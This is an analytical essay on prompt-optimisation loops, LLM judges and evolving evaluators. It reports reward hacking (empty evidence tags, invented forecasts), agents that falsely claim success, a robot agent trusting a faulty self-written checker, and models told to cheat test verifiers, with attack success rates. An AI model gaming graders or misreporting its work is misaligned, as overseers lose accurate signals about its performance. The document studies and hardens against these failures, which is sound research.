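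The free-form suites matter most. They have 100 and 47 cases, more than half of Wahi's contract and compliance cases. Each case has a written statement of what a good answer must do, and the judge decides whether the answer does it. The pass rate in these suites therefore counts the answers that one model judged acceptable by reading them, although Wahi calls the rerun "the ground truth for retention" and says it measures reality, while the Teacher only reads text. The pass rate is still better evidence than the Teacher's approval, because the judge reads the answers the reviewer produced with the new prompt.

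The code-quality labels have a similar weakness. A model supplied 39 of them, and humans scored the other 15 directories. The model's scores for those 15 were within 0.3 points of the human scores on average. But Wahi had tuned the model on the same 15, so its error on the other 39 is unknown and probably larger.

### Two identical term limits

The Teacher's main job is to distinguish general rules from memorised ones. It can't reject every specific number, because real contract policy contains many of them. Wahi has it check whether the rule would still be correct on a case the Optimizer has never seen, and whether it is correct because of something in the field or in the test set.

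Suppose the Optimizer adds the sentence "Reject any initial term longer than twelve months." If the limit comes from the company's rulebook, Wahi counts it as a domain rule. If the Optimizer chose twelve because three failing clauses ran for 18, 24 and 36 months, he counts it as memorised, even though the wording is identical. A limit of 15 months would also have rejected all three clauses.

Wahi concludes that no mechanical check can separate the two rules, because they differ only in origin. But the Teacher can't distinguish two identically worded rules either unless it has the source of the number, and Wahi doesn't describe it receiving the rulebook. The harness could require the Optimizer to quote the rulebook passage behind each new limit, and a short program could confirm that the passage exists. A lawyer or a model would still have to decide whether the passage supports the rule.

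The Teacher applies stricter rules to examples. Each one must replace names and dates with placeholders and reconstruct a pattern instead of quoting a case. It must also include a scenario, its governing principle, a wrong action and a right one. Wahi expects the requirement to state a principle to be the most effective, since an example that only teaches one case has no principle to state. A language model could probably invent a plausible one, though. The Teacher also looks for identifiers that occur in only one training case. Code could do both this check and the search for copied runs of ten or more words better.

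A prompt can improve an agent even when much of it is memorised text. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA to improve an agent that writes reports with citations. The optimiser had 24 training questions and 24 validation questions, and the researchers tested the result on 500 questions about other topics. Nearly half of the winning prompt was memorised answers, but the average reward on the new topics still rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The memorised answers did not raise the reward even on the training questions they came from, so the gain came from the rest of the prompt.

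A Teacher following Wahi's rubric would have rejected that prompt, and the loop would have lost the gain unless the Optimizer removed the answers within its three attempts. On the validation questions, the reward rose from 0.672 to 0.874, about two and a half times the gain on new topics. Lumer and colleagues attribute the difference to choosing the best of several candidates with a noisy judge and few questions. This larger problem doesn't show in the prompt's wording, so a Teacher reading the prompt would have missed it.

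### What the Teacher and the checks still miss

The Teacher reads text that another model wrote to get its approval, and Wahi describes this as close to the worst case for an LLM judge. The Teacher approved all six patches that then lowered the pass rate.

Retries make a wrong approval more likely. If the Teacher approves a fifth of bad drafts, an Optimizer with three independent attempts will get a bad draft approved 49 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8³). The real figure could be higher, because the Optimizer retains the Teacher's objections between attempts. Wahi admits that a patch accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may just be better at getting the Teacher's approval.

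His scorecard could help settle this, because it records the number of retries and the pass rate after each iteration. If patches approved on the third attempt fail the retention test more often than those approved on the first, the Optimizer may be learning to persuade. Wahi doesn't report this comparison, and it would not be conclusive, because harder problems might also need more attempts.

If PROCTOR gave the Optimizer only a yes or no, the Optimizer might write worse patches. When Lumer and colleagues replaced separate feedback on each aspect of the citations with one overall number, the resulting prompts did worse than the original prompt on new topics.

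The mechanical checks catch only the faults their author listed. Wahi also names three kinds of failure that he has no deterministic way to fix. Examples include the judge that ranked a stray semicolon above an illegal 36-month term and the one that required a standard phrase.

Lawyers could reduce the first problem by marking the most serious violation in each test clause, so code could check whether the reviewer flagged it. The reviewer that found the 36-month term would then have passed. Explanations are harder to check with code, because the lawyers can't list every valid way to describe a defect.

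### A patch that pleases both models

Wahi argues that the other layers limit the Teacher's errors. The Teacher can't approve a patch that the mechanical checks reject, it never sees the holdout cases, and a canary will expose a score that came from stolen answers.

A version of his boilerplate patch shows where this argument fails. Suppose the Optimizer adds the sentence "Begin every explanation by naming the type of breach and the obligation it affects." The patch contains one edit and no examples, needs no tools and doesn't change the output format, so it passes the mechanical checks. The Teacher approves it because it is short, clear and applicable to any contract. The judge scores explanations higher when they include those terms, so the pass rate rises on both the training cases and the holdout. The reviewer hasn't stolen anything, so it still fails every canary. The loop keeps the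 patch, but the reviewer finds no more breaches than before.

The layers therefore limit errors that at least one of them can detect, such as a patch that breaks the output format, but not a preference that the Teacher and the judge share. In the compliance suites, a builder could look at the parts that code scores. If a patch improves the explanations but not the verdicts or quoted passages, a person should read some of the answers. Code doesn't score any part of the free-form suites, so the builder would need a different grader for them.

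A stronger grader would help. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to satisfy lists of criteria, with another model as the grader. Three frontier judges from different families then checked the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. On medical questions, the share that all three judges rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training with a weak grader, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with a stronger one.

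The stronger grader made far fewer mistakes, but they were of the same kinds, such as accepting an answer that met only one of two required conditions. It also couldn't correct gaps in the criteria. Judges using the lists of criteria preferred the trained model, while judges comparing the answers without them preferred the original. The study changed a model's weights over hundreds of training steps, so its percentages can't be carried over to a short prompt loop.

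A judge from the same family as the grader may also underestimate the damage. In medical consultations, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured a larger decline with judges from two other families than with one from the grader's own family. The same two judges preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing, so the harm varied by field. Wahi reports no results from a judge outside PROCTOR's model family, so it is unclear how much of the gains would remain under one.

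Some gains survive a change of judge. The improvement Lumer and colleagues measured persisted under a judge from another model family. In a study closer to Wahi's, *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) found that legal prompts tuned for a lenient judge did better under a strict judge than prompts tuned for a strict judge did under a lenient one. A drop in score under a new judge may therefore depend partly on which judge the loop used first.

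### The proposed judge with four roles

Wahi suggests replacing the single judge with four models. He thinks one judge has too many jobs because it has to collect the facts, argue for and against the work, and then decide. In practice, it argues whichever side it leans towards, which for his code judge was usually the favourable one.

| Role | Job when grading code |
|---|---|
| Examiner | Lists facts, such as which resources the code acquires and releases, without judging them |
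| Advocate | Argues for the highest score that the facts support |
| Challenger | Argues for a lower score and triggers fixed limits on it |
| Adjudicator | Checks the Challenger's findings against the facts, then gives its reasons and its scores in that order |

A confirmed serious memory leak or unhandled failure limits the robustness score to at most 2 out of 5, and global state or one huge file limits the maintainability score to the same level. The overall score can't exceed the score for any quality rated 3 or lower. If the new judge confirmed the leak in the backend service that Wahi's judge overrated, the service's robustness score would fall from 4 to at most 2.

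Wahi has not run this design and makes no claims about its performance. His argument for the limits also conflicts with his data. He says they are the kind of change that worked when he tried to repair the judge, but the change that worked was reversing the output order. Two earlier rounds added score limits, with no clear gain.

A limit is a fixed rule, but a model still decides whether the defect that triggers it exists. Wahi's judge processed the relevant code in the library that silently discarded errors, but labeled it defensive. The Advocate might make the same argument, and an Adjudicator from the same model family might accept it. Where ordinary software can detect a defect reliably, a program could apply the limit without input from either model.

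The closest experiment is *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* by Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026). They gave open models 300 claims, each with a fixed set of evidence. An Advocate and a Challenger quoted passages, and code checked that the quotations were genuine. An auditor then judged what each passage established, without access to the other models' interpretations, and code worked out the verdict.

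| Method | Correct verdicts, of 300 |
|---|---|
| One judge, 9 billion parameters | 186 |
| One judge from the same family, 27 billion parameters | 156 |
| The smaller judge asked five times, majority verdict | 196 |
| The separate roles alone | 153 to 164 |
| The smaller judge, overruled whenever the roles reached a verdict | 195 |

The roles did poorly alone because they reached no verdict on almost half of the claims. As a second opinion, they added nine correct verdicts, but asking the same judge five times added ten at a similar cost. The result depended heavily on which model served as the auditor and very little on which models argued. Fact-checking differs from grading code, and these roles had no score limits, but the experiment suggests that Wahi's Adjudicator would matter more than his Advocate and Challenger. Any test of his design should include a comparison with several runs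 of the existing judge.

A strict role can also make scores too low. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a strict judge and a lenient judge discuss Korean essays, then averaged their scores. People gave the essays 3.49 out of 5 on average, a single judge gave 3.35 and the pair gave 2.90. Two neutral judges who discussed the essays gave 3.25, so the strict role caused most of the drop. Scores were still too low when different models played the two roles. Wahi's code judge was too generous in the cases he describes, so a strict role might bring it closer to human scores. A strict role would probably make his contract judge worse, because it already failed good answers over punctuation.

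Other evidence on debate is mixed. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes an earlier system in which debate improved correlation with human judgments by roughly 10 to 16 per cent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that panels usually help and debates often hurt. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), listening to a debate helped human judges but not LLM judges, and panels of seven were not reliably better than panels of three.

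### How much different judges add

A panel is most useful when its members make different mistakes. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. However many similar judges a builder added, the total could not exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member. On a second set of questions, it scored 77.7 per cent and its best member 84.2 per cent.

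Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each model chose the better answer 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they gave only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Among the frontier models tested, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company.

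Adding five small open models to six frontier judges raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority verdict was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for just the three frontier judges from different companies. Adding weak judges can therefore increase independence while lowering accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between LLM judges and another kind of automated judge.

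These results seem to conflict with the medical study, in which judges from other families detected damage that the grader's own family understated. The studies probably measured different errors. On ordinary questions, many judges get the same difficult cases wrong. An optimiser also finds weaknesses specific to the judge that scores it, and judges from another family may not share them.

For the contract company, a judge from another model family would therefore add little as an extra vote inside the loop. It could be more useful outside the loop, grading the first and last prompts without influencing any patch. If the regular judge's scores rose sharply and the outside judge's scores did not, the lawyers should read the answers. Agreement between the two would be weaker evidence than disagreement, because both could make the same mistake.

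### What no automated gate can guarantee

*The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that no program can accept every real improvement and reject everything else, even when success only means that a program eventually stops and prints 1. In this case, the current program fails, and the gate must decide whether to replace it with a new one.

The proof constructs a new program that runs the gate on its own code. If the gate approves the program, it prints 0 and fails, so the gate has accepted a useless change. If the gate rejects the program, it prints 1 and succeeds, so the gate has missed an improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

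Making the gate random doesn't help. If it gave the right answer at least two-thirds of the time, an ordinary program could work through all its possible coin tosses and choose the more likely answer. That program would be the perfect gate that the proof rules out. Hiding the gate's code may stop an optimiser from finding a program the gate fails on, but that program still exists. The theorem covers both LLM judges and deterministic checks, because both are programs, but it doesn't cover a gate that asks a person.

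This limit has little direct effect on PROCTOR. A patch to the contract prompt is a few sentences, and the reviewer that follows it can't run the gate from inside a sealed environment. PROCTOR also tests a finite number of cases, and a time limit blocks the proof's construction, because a program that had to run the whole gate first would time out. Wahi's failures had more ordinary causes, such as wrong labels, careless error handling and a judge that favoured certain phrases.

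A second result in *The Self-Improvement Problem* is closer to his experience. Suppose a program can solve ten tasks but takes too long on all of them, so it scores 0 on a timed test. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another. After five updates, the program scores 5 but can solve only five tasks. The gate accepts all five updates because it correctly measures a higher score each time.

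The paper recommends occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would reveal this loss. In the contract loop, the loss might instead affect kinds of contract that the suite doesn't contain, or faults that the judge overlooks. A longer time limit would not reveal either, so the company would need to test on new contracts and have lawyers grade the answers.

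## Repairing or replacing the evaluator during the run

PROCTOR's loop can change the prompt but not the judge, the checks or the reference answers, so the optimiser can't lower the standard. However, every fault in the standard lasts until a person notices it. Wahi's passage-matching program, which failed good answers for quoting too few words, would have kept failing them in every run.

A fixed evaluator can also stop giving useful information. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ran a loop in which language models wrote scientific papers for a fixed LLM reviewer. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 validation papers, so no new writer could score higher. It matched the actual accept-or-reject decisions on only 78 per cent of real papers, so its approval is weak evidence that the generated papers were good.

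Tests written in code have faults too. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites an analysis of 413 episodes in which an agent controlling a robot failed according to the benchmark. It attributes 79 of these failures to a requirement that the instructions didn't state and 19 to a test that contradicted the instructions, which together make up nearly a quarter of the total. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "silent failure" for a wrongly withheld pass like these, and "phantom success" for credit given to work that doesn't fulfil the instruction.

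These faults are a reason to let a loop repair its evaluator. The risk is that the loop will end up with an evaluator that gives higher scores for the same work.

### A robot that relied on its own checker

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write control programs for robots. In one simulated condition, the agent had no instructions and no outside judge, so it chose its own practice tasks and wrote its own test of success. One agent, running on Claude Opus 5, wrote a checker to decide whether the robot had placed an object correctly and calibrated it on 16 attempts. Only three had failed, and in all three nothing had moved, so a checker that only detected movement could have got all 16 right.

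The checker reported success in 699 later attempts and was wrong in 91 per cent of them. The robot stopped trying whenever the checker reported success, so 637 attempts ended without another grasp. The agent also saved the verdict in its memory as a fact, and every later session inherited it.

This run scored 4.6 per cent overall, compared with 15.5 and 23.6 per cent for two other runs with the same set-up. The checker probably explains part of the gap, but chance may also contribute, since Wang and colleagues saw a 20.9-point difference between two identical runs of another model. The final scores came from a sealed judge, whose success tests and starting positions the agent could not access. The agent never saw those scores during practice, so it had no reason to doubt the checker.

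Other agents also judge their own work badly. In *RUIBench* (2026), two coding agents that controlled robots claimed to have finished in 82 and 71 per cent of the episodes they failed. A fresh judge recognised 70 and 81 per cent of these false claims from the last camera images the agents had received, so the agents often had the evidence they needed. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) reports that self-improving programs' own checks missed 63 per cent of 201 failures in the video game Seaquest and 84 per cent of 415 failures in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps.

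### Replacing the judge between epochs

The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its evaluators but doesn't let them approve themselves. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change is beneficial. The Red Queen hypothesis in biology is that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

The system keeps an archive of codebases. Each contains agents that do the task, evaluators, and a meta-agent that edits the codebase to produce new versions. The meta-agent can rewrite an evaluator but not the program that scores the candidates, whereas loops that can edit their whole harness can change the scoring program too.

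The method needs an anchor, a fixed set of examples with labels from outside the loop. For the contract reviewer, this could be 50 explanations that the lawyers have marked as good or bad.

1. The harness freezes the current judge, which grades every candidate prompt until the next checkpoint. The time between checkpoints is called an epoch.
2. During the epoch, the loop writes rival judges and tests them against the lawyers' marks.
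3. At the checkpoint, the judge with the best result on the anchor takes over. A tie keeps the current judge, and no judge's opinion of another counts.
4. If the judge has changed, the harness deletes every result that depended on the old one. It regrades old prompts only when the search returns to them.

The harness compares judges using a cautious estimate of their accuracy, the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, where S and F are the numbers of right and wrong answers. If the current judge was right on 40 of 50 explanations, its estimate is about 0.69. A candidate judge that was right on five out of five gets only 0.61, so a short lucky streak isn't enough to replace the current judge.

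Deleting the old grades is essential. When Iacob and colleagues kept them, the ranking of candidates hardly changed after a new reviewer took over, and replacements eventually stopped. To limit regrading, the system doubles the number of evaluations between checkpoints, so total regrading is at most twice the number of evaluations in the run.

If each judge's estimate is within η of its true accuracy Q on the anchor, then

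Q(new judge) ≥ Q(old judge) − 2η.

If estimates are accurate to within 3 points, a new judge can be at most 6 points worse than the old one. This guarantee covers only the anchor's examples. The loop uses these examples at every checkpoint, so a judge can overfit them, just as a prompt can overfit a holdout that has been reused too often.

The researchers compared the system with a similar search with frozen evaluators. In the two coding tasks, ordinary tests graded the coder throughout, and the evolving reviewer was an extra signal. In paper and proof writing, the evaluator was the only signal.

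| Task | Anchor for the evaluator | Frozen evaluator | Evolving evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software projects (DeepSWE) | Patches that passed or failed tests | 21 of 28 solved | 23 of 28 solved |
| Programming exercises (Polyglot) | Code changes that reviewers accepted or rejected | 116 of 166 solved | 119 of 166 solved |
| Scientific papers | Real accept-or-reject decisions | 21.8% accepted | 38.8% accepted |
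| Olympiad proofs | Human grades | 3.73 out of 7 | 4.33 out of 7 |

The coding gains are only two and three tasks. On DeepSWE, the reviewer's verdicts probably contributed little. The winning coder appeared after three changes of reviewer, but every reviewer except the last one in the run accepted more than 80 per cent of failing patches. The last accepted only 21 per cent of failing patches but also rejected 65 per cent of correct ones. If the gain is real, it may have come from code that the coder and reviewer share. Some 83 per cent of the accepted code changes affected both roles, so work on the reviewer could have improved the coder directly.

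The paper-writing result is stronger. One of the four LLM reviewers on the final panel came from the evolving system, but the acceptance rate still rises from about 26 to 42 per cent without that reviewer. No human read the papers, though. The lead in proof writing is less secure. The two systems tied at 3.73 when the evolving system used an amount of search compute closer to the baseline's. Its better score took about four times as many tokens as the baseline, and that score falls to 4.03 without the system's own grader on the panel. A prover designed by people scored 4.08 with the same graders.

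The frozen-evaluator search found the most accurate paper reviewer, at 88 per cent compared with 84 per cent for the evolving system. But that reviewer accepted 45 per cent of human papers and 64 to 86 per cent of papers by the AI writers. To counter this bias, Iacob and colleagues gave later reviewers credit for rejecting AI papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30 per cent of both kinds, but its accuracy on human papers fell to 80 per cent. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two sets of papers are equally good, which nobody checked. A quarter of the new reviewer's score depended on rejecting AI papers whose quality was unknown.

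### Growing a metric from ten examples

*Who Grades the Grader?*, by Zhang and colleagues, starts with even less outside information. Their system, Double Ratchet, alternates between improving an agent's skills and improving the metric that grades them. The metric combines small detectors that each check for one kind of fault, such as a claim without a citation. An output passes if the combination finds no fault. Most detectors are ordinary code, but some use an LLM to answer one narrow question.

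Only ten tasks have reference answers that the metric loop can use. An LLM compares outputs with these references and labels them as passes or failures. The loop then scores each candidate metric e by

S(e) = A_dev(e) · A_train(e)^w − λC(e),

where A_dev is its agreement with those labels and A_train is its agreement with the majority of the detectors on a larger set of unlabelled outputs. C is the size of the metric, and w and λ are small constants. A metric that passes everything can match only half the labels, because five of the ten examples are clear failures. Two further guards reject any metric that has no opinion on the ten examples or gives the same verdict on everything.

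The researchers tested the system on short Python programs, database queries and report sections. They compared it with the same skill loop using real tests or, for reports, the best available rubric. Double Ratchet achieved 106, 110 and 88 per cent of that loop's peak gain on held-out tasks. The excess over 100 in the first two figures is within the noise of three runs.

These figures are weak evidence that the metric graded well. On database queries, it agreed with the real tests only 50 per cent of the time. When the team removed the anchor guards in the report task, the metric collapsed in all three runs, passing 94 to 100 per cent of training attempts. Yet agents trained without the guards scored as well on held-out tasks as those trained with them. Practice seems to have improved the skills regardless of the grades. Ground truth may also have helped choose the skills, because the paper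 ties the skill loop's rollbacks to the locked test set. The guards matter most to a company that wants to use the finished metric, for example to decide which reports to release.

The report task also produced a clear case of reward hacking. The rubric gave credit for tags that link a figure to its evidence. With the evolved skills, reports had tags in place of figures, and at worst about 30 per cent of tags had no number beside them. The reports also contained made-up forecasts, stated confidently. The rubric score rose by 0.26, but a stronger LLM judge outside the loop preferred the original outputs in 88 per cent of the pairs it decided.

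For the repair, the team added one detector for tags without numbers and gave the agent clearer feedback. Empty tags fell to about 1 per cent, but the outside judge still assessed the reports unfavourably. Its stated reasons were about the tags themselves, which the task required. The team explained the required format to the judge and had it compare the same outputs again. The table gives the share of decided pairs in which the judge preferred the evolved report.

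| | Judge without the format rules | Judge with the format rules |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 12.2% | 51.5% |
| After the repair | 12.6% | 77.0% |

Both faults seem to have been real, since the repair helped only after the judge's instructions described the format. But the researchers rewrote those instructions after seeing a result they thought was wrong, and a team that keeps doing this will eventually get a judge whose grades match its own opinion. Blind grading by people would be a better test of the repair.

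### Attacking and repairing a test

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers, the programs that decide whether an agent has completed a task. The researchers asked three language models to get full marks on 1,860 command-line tasks without doing the work. The models succeeded on 409 (22 per cent), according to an LLM judge. The researchers checked the first 49 of these by hand and found no false alarms. Because they had told the models to cheat, the 22 per cent measures how many tests an agent could fool, not how often agents cheat unprompted.

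To repair the tests, the team first moved each verifier into a separate sandbox and copied in only the files it needed to grade. An attacking model then read the verifier's code and tried to pass without completing the task. If a judge confirmed the cheat, another model proposed a repair, which had to pass three checks:

- A review confirmed that the repair didn't remove an important check or change the task.
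- Every stored honest solution still passed.
- A new agent, with no hints, could still solve the task.

The next attack targeted the repaired verifier, and this cycle repeated for up to 15 rounds. A relatively weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, attacked and repaired the verifiers on Terminal Bench, and the researchers then tested them against stronger models. The table gives success rates per attempt on 102 tasks, before and after the whole process.

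| Model | Honest attempts | Attacks without the verifier's code | Attacks with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% → 92.5% | 43.5% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% → 91.2% | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7% → 79.1% | 23.2% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 40.2% |

The repairs stopped most attacks by models that couldn't read the verifier's code, with almost no harm to honest work. Models that could read the code still succeeded about half the time, so it should stay private where possible. More rounds of repair helped, but by less each time. When Opus 5 could read the code, its attack success rate fell by 19 percentage points in the first two rounds and by 4 in the last five.

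The three checks on repairs are necessary because a repair could otherwise stop attacks by making the verifier reject everything, including honest work. Without the checks, attacks by Opus 5 with the code succeeded slightly less often (57.5 per cent), but its honest success rate fell to 71.2 per cent. Even with the checks, Gemini's honest success rate on another set of 155 tasks fell from 92.5 to 84.5 per cent.

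The method also has trouble with the hardest tasks. Zeng and colleagues used only tasks that the weaker model could solve. Each repair needs a new honest solution before the loop accepts it, so a task that only a stronger model can solve would fail that check even if the repair were good.

### What each method keeps fixed

All three methods change the evaluator, but each tests the changes against something the loop can't rewrite. The robot agent had no comparable check during practice.

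| Method | What changes | What stays fixed during the run | Where the fixed part comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | LLM evaluators, at checkpoints | Labelled examples and the scoring program | Human decisions and grades, or test results |
| Double Ratchet | The choice and combination of detectors | Ten reference answers and a locked test set | Reference answers, software tests and a report rubric |
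| Verifier hardening | The test code and the files it receives | The task instruction and the initial stock of honest solutions | The benchmark's makers and earlier agent runs |
| Robot's own checker | Nothing, once the agent had written it | The sealed judge, which the agent couldn't consult | The simulator's success tests |

Verifier hardening relies most on models. An LLM decides whether an attack was a cheat, and if it is wrong, the resulting repair could block legitimate solutions. Stored solutions reveal this only if one uses the blocked approach, and the new agent reveals it only if it happens to try that approach.

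A fixed anchor isn't necessarily representative. The robot agent's 16 attempts outnumbered Double Ratchet's ten examples, but they contained only one kind of failure. In the contract loop, the optimiser would gradually produce explanations unlike the 50 the lawyers marked at the start, and a judge could match all 50 marks while overrating the new ones. At each checkpoint, the lawyers could mark a few explanations from the latest prompt and add them to the original set. The harness would then have to retest the current judge and its rivals on the enlarged set, because scores on the two sets wouldn't be comparable.
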